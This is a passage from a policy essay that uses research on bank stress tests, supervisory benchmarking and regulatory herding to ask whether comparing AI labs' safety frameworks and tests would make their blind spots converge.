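| Both banks hold half of each kind | 3% | 3% | 3% |

Mixing makes each bank much safer, but the banks now fail only together, and a joint failure is about two and a half times as likely as before. Since the chance of any failure drops sharply, mixing is a bad idea only if a joint failure does far more harm than a single one. Similarly, a lab that replaced its own tests with a mixture of everyone's best ones would probably miss fewer problems, but the other labs would miss the same ones.

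Research on banks is mixed on whether diversity makes the financial system more stable. In *Banking Stability*, which covers US bank holding companies from 2000 to 2021, greater differences between banks were associated with lower systemic risk, the danger that trouble spreads through the whole financial system. But in the simulations of *Bankruptcy Cascades in Interbank Markets*, differences between banks that lend to each other made the system less stable. Both papers deal with what banks own and owe, so they are at best indirect evidence about diversity in how banks measure risk.

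### Why being wrong together costs less

In 1990 the economists David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein published a model of managers who care about their reputations. Employers can't observe ability directly, but they know that capable managers tend to reach the same conclusions because they respond to the same facts. A manager who departs from the others therefore looks less capable, while one who makes the same mistake as everyone else can blame bad luck. As a result, some managers will ignore their own evidence and follow the rest.

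Persaud saw this among investors, who find it hard to tell their trustees that they use a risk system nobody else uses. "Investors generally approve of experimentation," he wrote, "but only with other peoples' money." Banks have another reason to act alike. A government may let one bank fail, as Britain did with Barings, but will probably rescue them if they all make the same mistake.

The head of testing at an AI lab might have to choose between the tests that all the other labs use, which miss a dangerous ability 10% of the time, and a trial of her own, which misses it 5% of the time. If the common tests fail, she and her counterparts at every other lab have a bad month, but if her own trial fails, she loses her job. If losing the job is four times as bad for her as the bad month, her expected loss is twice as high with her own trial, even though it misses the ability half as often.

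A ranking could make this worse by showing which labs depart from the usual tests. A law like California's, which requires labs to explain how they use industry-consensus practices, could also make it worse, because a company's lawyers will find common practices easier to defend. Labs may even have an incentive similar to the bank rescue, since a government would probably find it easier to restrict one company's model than every leading model at once.

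Learning and herding can look alike because both lead labs to adopt their rivals' tests, but they should differ in which tests labs drop. A lab that is learning will keep an unusual test that has found something its rivals missed, while a lab that is herding will drop it or stop publishing the results. If labs are herding, we should also see regulators and journalists treat a lab more gently after an incident if it ran the usual tests than if it relied on its own.

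One objection is that people herd even when nobody officially compares them. Kellard (2020) found that hedge funds herd, although perhaps less than other large investors. Their managers share and analyse trades in small, trusted groups, partly to seem legitimate and protect their reputations. AI researchers also talk to each other, whether or not anyone ranks their labs.

Romano (2019), in *Pitfalls of Global Harmonization of Systemic Risk Regulation*, accepts that banks may herd without regulators' encouragement, but thinks common rules make herding easier by giving banks a focal point to gather around. That seems right, and it means that what a comparison rewards matters a lot. Labs that want to stay close to each other will probably adopt whichever method scores well, whether or not it is the best available.

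### Copying when nobody knows what works

The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked in 1983 why organisations in the same field become alike, even when this doesn't make them work better. They gave three reasons. Governments and other powerful bodies press organisations to conform. Organisations that don't know what works copy those that seem successful. And professionals with the same training and contacts bring the same ideas to the organisations they work for.

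Regulators can push institutions to adopt a method that doesn't suit them. Persaud complained that they were pressing insurers and fund managers to adopt value at risk, although long-term investors can often wait for prices to recover. He invented an investor called Felicity Foresight, who knows at the start of each year which ten currency trades will do best. She still loses money almost every year, because her risk system makes her sell whenever a trade shows a temporary loss. Goodhart and Wagner (2012), in *Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system*, made a similar complaint about regulators who spread "best practice". They wrote that, taken to the extreme, this would give every institution the same risk management and the same reaction to a shock.

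Something similar could happen to a developer that publishes its models' weights. If it copied the safety framework of a lab that offers its models only online, it might promise to watch for suspicious users and cut them off, which it can't do once people run the model on their own computers. A comparer that gave marks for monitoring users would encourage the developer to make the promise anyway.

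Uncertainty can lead labs to copy each other even without official pressure. Persaud noted that the easiest way to catch up with people who seem better informed is to follow them. Suppose five labs decide in turn whether a new test for deceptive behaviour is good enough, and it isn't. Each lab tries out the test, with a 30% chance of a misleadingly good result. There is a 9% chance that the first two labs both get such a result and adopt the test. The third lab's tryout goes badly, but its staff reason that two good results outweigh one bad one and adopt the test too. The fourth and fifth labs do the same. If each lab had trusted only its own tryout, the chance of all five making the mistake would have been about 0.24%.

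If labs copy for this reason, they should copy most where the evidence is weakest, for example in tests for deception. Newer frameworks should repeat the odd choices of older ones, including those nobody can justify. If official pressure matters more, several labs should change their methods soon after new guidance appears, even if nobody has learned anything new about the risk.

Copying is still an improvement for a lab that would otherwise do nothing. The chain of mistakes in the example also depends on each lab knowing what the others decided but not what they found. If the third lab had seen the first two labs' data, its staff might have noticed that both results were flukes. A comparer could therefore reduce blind copying by publishing evidence along with the scores, including evidence from labs that rejected a test.

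Publishing more has its own dangers, though. Daníelsson and colleagues favoured banks reporting their positions to the regulator, so that it could set better requirements or step in early, but were more doubtful about regulators publishing the combined positions. When banks all have the same public information, they rely less on what they know privately and act more alike. Publication may prevent a crisis that ignorance would have caused, but it makes any crisis that still happens worse.

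### Managing to the test

Banks also respond to the way supervisors measure them. Romano illustrates this with the risk weights that applied before the 2008 crisis.

| Asset | Capital needed for $1,000 of it | Amount that $40 of capital supports |
|---|---|---|
| Loan to a company | $80 | $500 |
| Mortgage loan | $40 | $1,000 |
| Highly rated mortgage-backed securities | $16 | $2,500 |

Mortgage-backed securities pay investors from the repayments on a large pool of mortgages. Under the common capital rules, a bank could hold five times as much in these securities as in company loans for the same amount of capital, so banks in many countries had the same reason to buy them. According to Romano, the low capital requirement for mortgages made some sense in the 1980s, when lenders demanded good credit histories. It stayed low after lenders began giving mortgages to much riskier borrowers. Romano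 argues that the common rules thus helped turn an American problem into a global one.

She connects this with Goodhart's law, best known in the form "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This can happen even if the rule-makers measure every risk correctly at first, because banks will look for assets that earn more than the measured risk would suggest, and these will often be the assets whose risk the rules now understate.

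A common standard for AI could have the same effect. Under the formula that Anterola and colleagues proposed, a model's estimated harm falls almost to zero if the lab sells it only to vetted customers. A lab with a dangerous model would therefore have a strong reason to choose vetted access. That would be good if the vetting worked, but if the formula overrated vetting, every lab would meet the standard while relying too heavily on the same weak safeguard.

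A simpler way for a lab to tailor its work to the test is to train a model, or adjust its safeguards, until the model does well on the comparer's questions. To detect this, researchers could write new questions about the same dangers and see whether the labs' models do noticeably worse on them. They could also check whether labs switch to ways of releasing models that face looser requirements under the standard.

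Keeping the details secret makes this kind of gaming harder. Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, explained in *Stress Testing Banks* (2013) that the Fed had decided not to publish its models in full, although bankers complained that they were a "black box". People who compare AI labs' frameworks could also keep some of their questions private, but outsiders can't check a secret test for mistakes.

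Some critics prefer crude rules that treat all assets alike. Kevin Dowd, in a paper for the Cato Institute, wanted Congress to ban regulators from modelling risk and to set a simple capital ratio instead. Romano, who is less hostile to regulation, also exempts a simple ratio of capital to total assets from her criticism, since it does not reward banks for holding the same things. But even a crude rule pushes banks towards some assets. If a safe government bond and a risky loan need the same capital, a bank has a reason to choose the loan, which pays more.

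### Losing the ability to see for oneself

The phrase "model monoculture" goes back at least to Bernanke's April 2013 speech. He feared that if the Fed revealed more about its models, banks would see less reason to maintain their own and would adopt the Fed's, which would make the stress test easier to pass. But all models have blind spots, he said, and a banking system that relied on one set of models would be vulnerable to "a single, common failure".

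Til Schuermann, who helped design the first US stress tests, had raised a similar concern three weeks earlier in *The Fed's Stress Tests Add Risk to the Financial System* (2013), published in The Wall Street Journal. He wrote that banks were increasingly "trying to mimic the Fed's results" instead of working out their own risks, as quoted in International Business Times. In *Stress testing convergence*, Gutierrez Gallardo, Schuermann and Duane (2016) explained why this might happen even if the Fed kept its models secret. As the results became more stable from year to year, banks could predict them better and hold only slightly more capital than the Fed would require. If the Fed's models missed a danger, the whole system might be short of capital at once.

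In October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish its models and scenarios and take public comments on them every year. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, set out ten objections in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025), which gives a fuller version of Bernanke's warning. Barr expected the yearly reviews to make the Fed's models slow to change. He also expected banks to complain about every assumption that raised their capital requirements and keep quiet about those that were too lenient. In the 2024 or 2025 stress test, the proposed models for loans, trading and operational losses would have made the banks look about $115 billion better capitalised.

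Barr's sixth objection was that banks would spend less on their own risk work once the test became routine, and would concentrate on the Fed's models and the narrow range of crises in its scenarios. They might then become worse at finding risks for themselves, and a "model monoculture" might develop. His seventh objection was that banks would buy more of whatever the models treated leniently, so that many of them would end up with the same assets. If both happened, banks would build up a shared risk while losing the staff and models that might have warned them about it.

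These were predictions about a proposal, and Barr offered no measurements to support them. He also wanted to keep the stress test, which he called critical to understanding weaknesses in the banking system. Bernanke likewise praised the Fed's practice of looking across many banks at once, because it shows which ones have unusual results or practices and need a closer look. Their warnings therefore count against publishing the examiner's models and making the test predictable, but much less against comparing banks.

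An AI lab has a limited number of people who can design new tests for dangerous abilities. If an organization comparing labs published a fixed set of tests each year, managers would probably move some of those people to preparing for those tests. The lab's scores might go up while its staff discovered less. Over several years, the lab's reports should then show a falling share of tests the organization hadn't asked for and fewer dangers that the lab was first to describe. Counting tests would not be enough, since a lab could run many variations of the same one.

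The best reply is that a required test can prompt risk work where there was little before. Thomas Day of Moody's Analytics argued in American Banker that stress tests made banks combine data and models for all their main risks, which they had often studied separately. He still feared "groupthink", which he blamed mainly on overly prescriptive rules and a law that made the Fed publish its own loss estimates. A lab with hardly any tests of its own has little independent work to lose, so a common test will probably help it. The danger is greatest at labs that already do original work, which are the ones other labs copy.

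Supervisors can also require independent work. Bernanke noted that banks had to write crisis scenarios based on their own risks as well as run the Fed's. He valued the differences between the Fed's results and the banks' because they could reveal something either side had missed. Schuermann has urged the Fed to go further and take account of the banks' own projections, according to *US Fed urged to curb reliance on its own stress-test models*. Someone comparing AI labs could similarly ask each lab to name one serious danger that the common tests don't cover and provide evidence about it.

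### Romano's case for varied rules

Romano's objection to common rules holds even if regulators judge risk at least as well as banks do. If one country's regulator makes a mistake, the damage may stay mostly in that country, but if all countries adopt the same mistaken rule, banks everywhere have a reason to take the same risk. Common rules are also slow to correct, because many governments have to agree on the change.

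Mistakes are likely because regulators don't know enough to choose the best rule. Romano cites a survey that found 31 ways of measuring systemic risk, based on ten definitions. Even a good measure can stop working when banks invent new products or find ways around it. AI regulators face at least as much uncertainty, and the models they want to measure change faster than most financial products.

Romano's remedy, which she first set out in 2014 in *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions*, is to keep the international rules but let countries depart from them. Other regulators would review a country's proposed rule, monitor its effects if they approved it, and withdraw permission if it increased the risk to the global system. Romano also wants regulators to experiment by applying different rules to different banks. She points to a 2004 trial in which the US Securities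 and Exchange Commission relaxed its limits on short selling (betting that a share will fall). The harm that company managers had predicted did not appear, and the commission changed the rule.

For AI, varying the rules by country would probably achieve less. There are few leading labs, and they sell much the same models around the world, so a lab might adopt one set of tests that satisfied every regulator. Varying the requirements by lab would make more sense. A lab could replace a standard test with its own if reviewers agreed that its test was at least as likely to find the danger.

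An advocate of common standards would reply that careless labs will ask for exceptions too, and that a lab can describe weak tests as original. Romano's scheme requires the applicant to persuade its peers, but that works only if they can recognise a bad test. She doesn't claim that diversity would prevent all crises or that it has no drawbacks. Freedom to depart from a common rule also helps only if someone uses it. Romano accepts that American regulators could have raised the requirements for risky mortgages on their own before 2008. They didn't, partly because politicians of both parties wanted more people to own homes.

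Goodhart and Wagner therefore proposed rewarding banks for being different, with lower capital requirements for those whose profits or share prices move less closely with those of other banks. They argued that without such a reward, banks become too similar even if regulators leave them alone, because a bank that copies its rivals ignores the extra risk this creates for everyone else. AI labs have no equivalent of share prices that would show how far their blind spots overlap, so anyone comparing the labs would have to judge the overlap from their methods.

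The critics' own remedy includes comparison, because reviewers can't tell whether an unusual method is valuable without comparing it with the usual ones. In the invented example of the five labs, a reviewer following Romano would have asked Lab E what its trial with beginners could find that Lab A's written questions could not, and would have given Lab E marks for a good answer.

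## Whether supervisory comparison has made banks more alike

Critics say that comparison makes banks more alike, which could happen in several ways. Suppose a bank expects to lose 6% of its credit-card loans in a recession, while other banks expect to lose 5% of theirs and the supervisor's model predicts 8%. The bank could lower its estimate to match its peers, or raise it to match the supervisor's. It could also keep its estimate, sell the card loans and buy assets for which the supervisor's model predicts lower losses, so that it needs less capital. If many banks made this trade, their assets would become more alike, even if their models stayed as varied as before.

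### Banks' forecasts and the Fed's

American stress tests offer a direct way to look for copying. From 2013, the Federal Reserve and the large banks both published forecasts of how each bank would do in the same hypothetical crisis, so the two forecasts for a bank differed mainly because the models did. Til Schuermann had pointed out that banks had incentives to imitate the Fed's models, and economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York looked for signs of this three times.

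Hirtle, Kovner and McKay (2014) added up the forecasts for the eighteen largest banks in *Becoming More Alike?*. *Are BHC and Federal Reserve Stress Test Results Converging?* (2015), a post on the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, extended the comparison by a year. (A BHC, or bank holding company, is a bank's parent company.) In 2014 the Fed expected these banks to lose $188 billion in the hypothetical crisis, while the banks expected to lose about $130 billion. In 2015 the figures were about $200 billion and $160 billion. The gap had been wider still in 2013, and it fell from about $58 billion in 2014 to about $40 billion in 2015.

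This apparent convergence in the totals did not extend to loan losses. A bank's net income is roughly its revenue after running costs, minus its losses. The Fed's and the banks' forecasts of revenue moved closer together, mostly before 2015. The gap between their forecasts of loan losses grew by $20 billion in 2014, mainly because the banks lowered theirs. It returned to about its 2013 size in 2015, mainly because the Fed lowered its own forecast towards the banks'. Loss forecasts for consumer loans converged over the period, while those for wholesale loans, which go mostly to businesses, moved apart.

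Some of the convergence in net income forecasts may reflect offsetting differences rather than closer agreement. In 2013 the Fed expected less revenue and larger loan losses than the banks did, and both differences lowered its net income forecast. In 2014 it still expected larger loan losses than the banks did, but it also expected more revenue, so the two differences partly cancelled out.

The gap between models' results can also change even if the models stay the same. Suppose one model adds one percentage point to loan losses for each point of extra unemployment, and another adds two. If unemployment rises by four points in the scenario, their results differ by four points. If it rises by five points in the next year's scenario, they differ by five. Someone looking only at the results would think that the modellers had changed their models.

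Following individual banks is therefore a better test. Liberty Street Economics' *Are BHCs Mimicking the Fed's Stress Test Results?* (2015) used data on all the banks in the tests, of which there were 31 by 2015. It first tried to predict each bank's forecast from the bank's own forecast and the Fed's forecast for that bank, both from a year earlier. If banks were copying the Fed, the Fed's earlier forecast should have been the better predictor. But for net income, revenue and loan losses, banks followed their own past forecasts, and the Fed's had no statistically significant effect.

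The economists then tested whether banks whose forecasts had been far from the Fed's moved towards them the next year. For example, a bank that had forecast loan losses of 4% when the Fed forecast 6% would add two points if it copied the Fed completely. This second regression estimated how much of the gap banks closed on average, allowing for changes in the Fed's own forecasts, which might reflect a harsher scenario or riskier loans. Banks closed part of the gap for revenue, but there was no significant effect for loan losses or net income. When the Fed had forecast a higher rate of loan losses than a bank, the bank lowered its own forecast the next year almost half the time. Even for revenue, the earlier gap explained little of the change in banks' forecasts.

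The second regression is also biased towards finding imitation. If a bank's forecast is too low one year by accident, it will probably rise the next year, which will look like copying if the Fed's forecast was higher. The result for revenue may therefore partly reflect this bias, while the lack of a result for loan losses is more convincing. But the economists had only two years of changes to study, which is very little for detecting a slow drift. They also worked for part of the Federal Reserve, which had an interest in the answer, although they wrote that the views were their own.

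Banks may still have had the opportunity to copy. Glasserman and Tangirala, whose work Liberty Street Economics discusses, argued that the Fed's loan-loss forecasts for each bank were predictable from one year to the next. But the banks' own forecasts were persistent too, as one would expect if their loans changed slowly. Hirtle and colleagues also pointed out that forecasts might converge without copying, because quite different models will give similar answers if it becomes clearer how a bank would do in a crisis.

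### Moving towards what the test favours

A bank that can predict the Fed's results can also keep its own models and change how much capital it holds. Gutierrez Gallardo and colleagues followed eighteen banks through the Fed's tests from 2012 to 2015. The crisis scenario lowered the banks' average capital ratio by a similar amount each year, between 3.8 and 4.4 percentage points. Some banks let their safety margins shrink. In the 2015 scenario, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley would have ended an average of only 0.2 points above one required minimum, and the banks that look after securities for investors would have averaged 0.6 points above another. Regional banks kept average margins of at least 2.2 points. Rising minimums explain some of the shrinkage, but the differences between types of bank suggest that a predictable test doesn't make all banks behave alike.

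The evidence of convergence is stronger for what banks own. *United They Fall* (Gandhi and Purnanandam, 2023) starts from a simple model in which banks can buy two kinds of asset. One loses a lot in the recession the regulator tests for. The other holds up better in that recession but carries a risk the test leaves out. A bank managing its own risk would consider both dangers, but a bank worried about the test cares mostly about the recession, so it buys more of the second asset, even if it is better at judging the first. Other tested banks have the same reason to do so. But if the tested risk is small enough, or banks easily meet the requirement, they may stick to what they know best.

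Gandhi and Purnanandam then studied the share prices of 50 banks large enough for the stress-test law to cover them, and of 172 smaller banks. They removed overall stock market movements and measured how closely each pair of banks' shares moved together. A correlation of 0 means two shares don't tend to move together, and 1 means they move in lockstep. The average correlation was 0.10 or less before the 2008 crisis and about 0.13 until 2013, the year of the first test under the new law. By the end of 2019 it had reached about 0.40. Insurers and other financial companies showed no similar rise.

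The tested banks' mixes of assets, loans and sources of income also converged more than those of untested banks. Across eighteen of the largest banks, the standard deviation of one important capital ratio in the severe scenario fell from over two percentage points in 2013 to just over one in 2018. The share prices of tested banks began to respond more similarly to most of the risks in the Fed's scenarios, such as market volatility and mortgage rates, though not to house prices. These banks also became more exposed to a group of risks unrelated to those scenarios, as the model predicted.

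The stress tests probably explain only part of this. After 2013 the correlation among banks rose by 0.19 more than in other industries, but by only about 0.07 more among tested banks than among untested ones, so much of the rise may have had another cause. Some other rules in the same law, including a cap on debit-card fees, also start at $10 billion of assets, the size at which stress tests began, so their effects are hard to separate from those of the tests.

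Gandhi and Purnanandam's best evidence for a causal effect comes from eight large banks that failed a test or passed it only conditionally. Afterwards, these banks' correlation with the other tested banks rose by about another 0.04. A change in interest rates or stock trading is unlikely to have affected only those banks at those times. But Gutierrez Gallardo and colleagues note that most failures were due to poor planning or risk management, not a lack of capital. Such a bank needs better planning more than different loans, so closer supervision after the failure may have contributed more to the rise than the bank's wish to hold assets that did well in the Fed's model.

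The New York Fed's results are compatible with these. A bank can forecast its loan losses in its own way and still buy the assets that the Fed's model treats leniently. The New York Fed's comparisons also stopped in 2015, and most of the rise in correlation came later. An AI lab could likewise keep its own tests but adopt the same safeguards or release methods as other labs, so anyone looking for convergence should track those choices too.

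None of this American evidence isolates the effect of comparing banks. The Fed's test helps set each bank's capital requirement, so banks would have had a reason to adapt to it even if the Fed had tested them one at a time and never published the results side by side.

### Europe's yearly comparison

The European exercises come closer to pure peer comparison, because banks run the same hypothetical portfolios through their own models. The article of EU law on these exercises, *Supervisory benchmarking of internal approaches for calculating own funds requirements*, forbids supervisors to cause herd behaviour when they act on the results. It also requires them to look closely at approaches with "particularly high or low diversity", so they are supposed to notice when models are too similar as well as too different. They must correct a model only if it clearly underestimates the capital a bank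 needs and differences in risk don't explain the underestimate.

The European Banking Authority (EBA) runs one exercise for trading risks and another for loans. For trading risks, it gives banks a list of financial instruments, which they value and combine into set portfolios. Each bank then estimates the risk of these portfolios, and the EBA sends national supervisors a list of outliers to investigate. In its latest *Market Risk Benchmarking Exercise*, the EBA (2026) compared 43 banks from 13 countries. It measures how much they disagree by ranking their answers and taking the two that lie a quarter of the way from the top and from the bottom:

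dispersion = (upper answer − lower answer) ÷ (upper answer + lower answer)

A dispersion of 14% means that the upper bank reports about a third more risk than the lower one for the same portfolio. At 43%, it reports two and a half times as much. The table gives the averages for value at risk and two other measures: stressed value at risk, which uses data from a past crisis, and the default and downgrade charge, which covers borrowers who fail to pay or whose credit ratings fall.

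| Exercise | Value at risk | Stressed value at risk | Default and downgrade charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 18% | 29% | 49% |
| 2021 | 27% | 31% | 43% |
| 2022 | 21% | 28% | 45% |
| 2023 | 16% | 21% | 42% |
| 2024 | 14% | 21% | 44% |
| 2025 | 14% | 27% | 43% |

Banks have clearly become more alike on the simplest measure, although starting from 2021 would exaggerate the change. They have hardly converged on the most complex one. If comparison were pushing banks towards a single model, one would expect them to converge more where they started furthest apart.

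Some of the improvement also has little to do with how banks model risk. Before banks estimate the instruments' risk, they report what the instruments are worth today. For currency instruments, the dispersion of those values fell from 19% to 3% in one year, mainly because the EBA had clarified how to book one type of contract, which banks had been treating in slightly different ways. The EBA likewise thought that the fall in dispersion it reported in 2019 was probably due to its switch to simpler instruments.

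The EBA also calculated value at risk from each bank's daily gains and losses using one common method. The results were usually closer together than the banks' own, but they still differed. Banks can choose which crisis years they use to calculate stressed value at risk, and the results varied less among banks that used 2008 and 2009 than among all banks. So common methods make results more alike, but banks that share a method can still get different results because they have chosen different data or left out different risks.

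The EBA's latest *Credit Risk Benchmarking Exercise* (2026), which looks back to 2015, shows that banks' estimates of how likely borrowers are to default have become more alike for several kinds of loan. Their estimates of how much they would lose in a default show no clear trend. In company lending, the gap between banks near the two extremes shrank from 3.5 percentage points to 2.5, but the middle half of the banks stayed about as far apart as before.

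The EBA suggests that regulators' work to harmonise estimates may explain this. In 2016 it began a programme of common rules on what counts as a default, how to estimate default rates and losses, and how to allow for a recession. The European Central Bank also carried out a large review of internal models. Banks in the yearly comparison were also changing their models to satisfy these rules, so the figures can't show how much the comparison added.

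The comparison may have mattered less than its critics fear. The EBA asked supervisors how they had used the latest results for 87 banks. In 49% of the answers, supervisors said they had not used the results to find new underestimates, and in many cases they were already dealing with the problems in other ways. Supervisors judged almost half of the banks' estimates adequate. For several types of loan, they judged about 10–13% of estimates unjustifiably low, while the share judged unjustifiably high rarely exceeded 5%.

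Because the law focuses on underestimates, supervisors have no duty to make an unusually cautious bank model less cautious, even though it stands out in the comparison. Someone comparing AI labs could follow the same rule by asking weak outliers to improve and leaving strict ones alone. But they would need to know whether an unusual test understates or overstates the danger, which is harder to tell for a new method of looking for dangerous abilities than for a bank's estimate of its losses.

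The remaining variation isn't all useful diversity either. Differences between banks' borrowers explain only part of it. Banks with more past defaults do report higher chances of default on average, but the EBA found wide overlaps between the estimates of banks with quite different records. For companies, the value of the collateral relative to the loan explained only about 15% of the variation in estimated losses after a default. Some of the rest may reflect real knowledge about borrowers, and some may be bad modelling.

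Banks also estimate loan losses for their published accounts, under accounting rules that leave them more freedom. These estimates usually vary more from bank to bank than those used to set capital requirements. For mortgages, the standard deviation of estimated losses after default was 112% of the average in the accounts and 38% in the capital calculations. The EBA gives several reasons for the gap, including minimum values in the capital rules and the greater sensitivity of accounting estimates to the economy. So banks' capital figures can look more alike than their underlying views of risk.

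The comparison of internal models leaves out banks that stop using them. Less than half of the lending in the EBA's data now falls under internal models, and the share has been declining. Banks that switch to the standard approach all use the same risk weights, so the banking system as a whole could come to measure risk more uniformly even if the remaining models stayed just as varied.

The EBA treats greater similarity as intended. In 2019 it called the exercises a "convergence tool", and its summary of the latest results says they help supervisors "promote best practices" (EBA, 2026). That is in tension with a law that bars corrections from leading to "preferred methods". In practice, the preferred methods came mostly from the separate programme of common rules.

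### Pressure from peers or a wish to hold less capital

Böhnke and colleagues (2023) found convergence in a broader measure, the ratio of risk-weighted assets to total assets, among 52 banks in 14 European countries that had adopted internal models. A bank with a lower ratio needs less capital for each euro it lends. The convergence is notable because internal models are supposed to reveal differences between banks, so the ratios might have been expected to spread out.

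Banks might do this because supervisors compare them, or simply because they want to hold less capital. Even if nobody compared them, those with the highest requirements would have the most to gain from lowering them, and the gap to the others would shrink. Looking at which banks moved helps to tell these explanations apart:

| Main cause | Banks with low estimates of risk | Banks with high estimates of risk |
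|---|---|---|
| Supervisors correct underestimates | Raise them | Leave them |
| Banks herd towards their peers | Raise them | Lower them |
| Banks want to hold less capital | Leave them | Lower them |

Böhnke and colleagues found that banks in riskier countries with lax supervision lowered their ratios, while banks elsewhere raised theirs. Differences in size, losses and national risk did not fully explain the pattern. The decreases are consistent with banks wanting to hold less capital where supervisors allowed it, especially since the ratios there seemed too low for the banks' real risks. That motive can't explain the increases elsewhere. Stricter supervision is a more likely reason, but the yearly comparison was only one part of it, so the results don't show that comparison made banks herd.

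The EBA's figures for company lending also suggest that correcting underestimates was not the only reason banks' estimates converged. The gap between the extremes narrowed by a full percentage point. Among the banks that estimate both defaults and losses themselves, a tenth still put the chance of default on loans to larger companies below 0.94%. Since no estimate can be below zero, the low end has almost certainly risen by less than a point, so some of the highest estimates must have come down. Those banks may have been herding or trying to save capital, but their borrowers may also have become safer.

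The EBA could learn more by following the outliers it reports to supervisors. If banks with unusually high estimates regularly lowered them after a comparison, even though their borrowers had not changed, that would be good evidence of herding or an attempt to reduce capital requirements. The EBA could tell these apart by looking at banks whose estimates were already average. They would keep lowering their estimates if they wanted to save capital, but not if they wanted to stay close to their peers.

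### The Fed opens its models

On 30 September 2026 the Federal Reserve's board voted 6 to 1 for a reform, proposed in October 2025, that opens the Fed's scenarios and important changes to its models to public comment every year. Banks had wanted this for years. Hintze (2026) traces the reform to a 2024 lawsuit over the secrecy of the Fed's models, which the banks' side blamed for volatile and sometimes unjustified results. The Fed first consulted the public on the scenarios for the 2026 test, and finalised them in February with few changes. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), it also left the capital requirements that depend on the test unchanged until 2027, so that the next requirements could use models that took account of the comments.

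*美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* (鲍, in Chinese) has the fullest account of the final stress test rules. Banks with large trading businesses will face two market shocks a year, and the one that causes the larger loss will count. From 2028 the Fed will also average each bank's two most recent results to set its capital requirement. The Fed expects the changes to cut the yearly swings in requirements by about half, without much effect on their overall level.

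Averaging alone could produce about that reduction. If a bank's results in four successive years call for extra capital of 3%, 5%, 3% and 5%, its requirement changes by two points every year without averaging but stays at 4% with it. Real results are less regular, but if each year's result is independent of the last, averaging still halves the typical change. This would make a bank's requirement easier to predict even if the Fed's models had not improved.

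Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, led the reform. regreport.info's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026) reports that she expected public feedback to improve the "transparency, effectiveness, and fairness of our models" and the Fed's accountability. After the vote, she argued that the reforms would keep the test resilient and give the public more assurance that capital requirements reflected banks' risks. Banking groups said openness would make the test more accurate and help banks plan.

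Part of this case addresses the fear of a monoculture. The Fed's models already help set the requirements of all 32 banks in the 2026 test, so one mistake can affect them all. If outsiders can examine the models, they may find mistakes that the Fed's staff have missed. *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms* (Campbell, 2026) reported that two provisions of the reform itself came from public comments. Using two market shocks should also make it harder for a trading bank to prepare for just one kind of crisis.

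But outside scrutiny improves a model only if people report errors in both directions. Michael Barr, who cast the only vote against, had objected that banks would complain mainly about errors that raised their capital requirements. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the campaign group Better Markets, wanted a bigger change. He thought the Fed should stop using the test to set capital requirements and use it more flexibly, to look for weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions. Banks would then have less to gain from copying the Fed's answers, but the Fed would need another way to decide how much capital they should hold.

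The Fed first asked for comments on its models in late 2025, which is too recent to show whether banks have started to copy them. The simplest check would be to repeat the New York Fed's test with newer data. If banks are converging on the Fed's models, their forecasts should begin to follow the Fed's past forecasts more closely than their own past forecasts, especially for loan losses, where the economists found no copying before. The Fed could also give American banks the same hypothetical portfolio every year, as the EBA does, which would show whether their models were converging even if their assets were not.

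Banks' loss forecasts could also converge because their models are improving, so researchers would need to compare the forecasts with actual losses. The imaginary crises never happen exactly as written, but banks also forecast losses for ordinary conditions. If the forecasts became more alike and more accurate, there would be little reason to worry. It would be a much worse sign if the banks' errors also became more alike, with more banks underestimating losses on the same kinds of loan in the same year.

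Researchers should also watch what banks buy. Anyone can use the Fed's published models to look for assets on which those models project smaller losses than banks' own models do. If tested banks bought more of those assets while similar untested banks did not, the tested banks would probably be responding to the test. That could happen even if every bank kept its own model and knew that the Fed's was too lenient.

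## Whether common models caused common failures in finance

The Fed's decision to publish its models has a precedent. From 2002 to 2008, another American regulator ran a stress test whose equations were all public, on two companies that then failed on the same day. Critics of common models can also point to the mistaken ratings of mortgage securities before 2008, the losses of computer-driven funds in August 2007 and the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023. These cases differ considerably in what the firms had in common and how much harm it did.

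### A published model that nobody updated

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy American mortgages from lenders or guarantee them, so that investors get their money even if homeowners stop paying. By mid-2008 they held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of mortgage debt. Congress had set up a regulator for them in 1992, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), and told it to base one of their capital requirements on a stress test. OFHEO took almost a decade to build the test, which came into force in 2002. That year, the economist Joseph Stiglitz and two co-authors wrote in a paper published by Fannie Mae that the risk of insolvency for companies meeting this standard was "effectively zero".

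Both companies reported more capital than the test required in all 24 quarters it applied. On 6 September 2008 the government took control of both, and the Treasury eventually gave them $187.5 billion. *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) examines why the test gave no warning.

Frame and colleagues concentrated on 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about three-quarters of the business. OFHEO had used loans made between 1979 and 1997 to estimate how the chance of default depended on things like the loan's age and its size relative to the value of the home, and it never updated that estimate. They gave OFHEO's model the actual path of house prices and interest rates, so that any remaining errors would come from the model itself. At the end of 2007 it predicted that about 0.5% of the loans would default within two years, but about 2% did. In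 2008 the actual figure reached 2.5%, while the prediction hardly changed.

Re-estimating the same model every quarter, using only the latest seven years of data, by itself roughly halved the errors after 2006. In the data from before 2000, people who had borrowed more than 90% of their home's value were about four times as likely to default as people who had borrowed less than 60%. In the data from 2001 to 2008, they were 16 times as likely. Adding local unemployment and house prices by county improved the forecasts further. Credit scores and missing paperwork, which many people blame for the crisis, made little difference.

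The law required the companies to hold capital of at least 0.45% of the mortgages they guaranteed. The table shows how much they would have lost on these mortgages in OFHEO's crisis scenario, according to each version of the model.

| Mortgage model | Estimated loss, third quarter of 2008 | When the loss first exceeded 0.45% |
|---|---|---|
| OFHEO's original | 0.51% | Third quarter of 2008 |
| The same model, updated every quarter | 1.7% | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
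| Updated, with extra variables | 3.7% | Near the end of 2007 |

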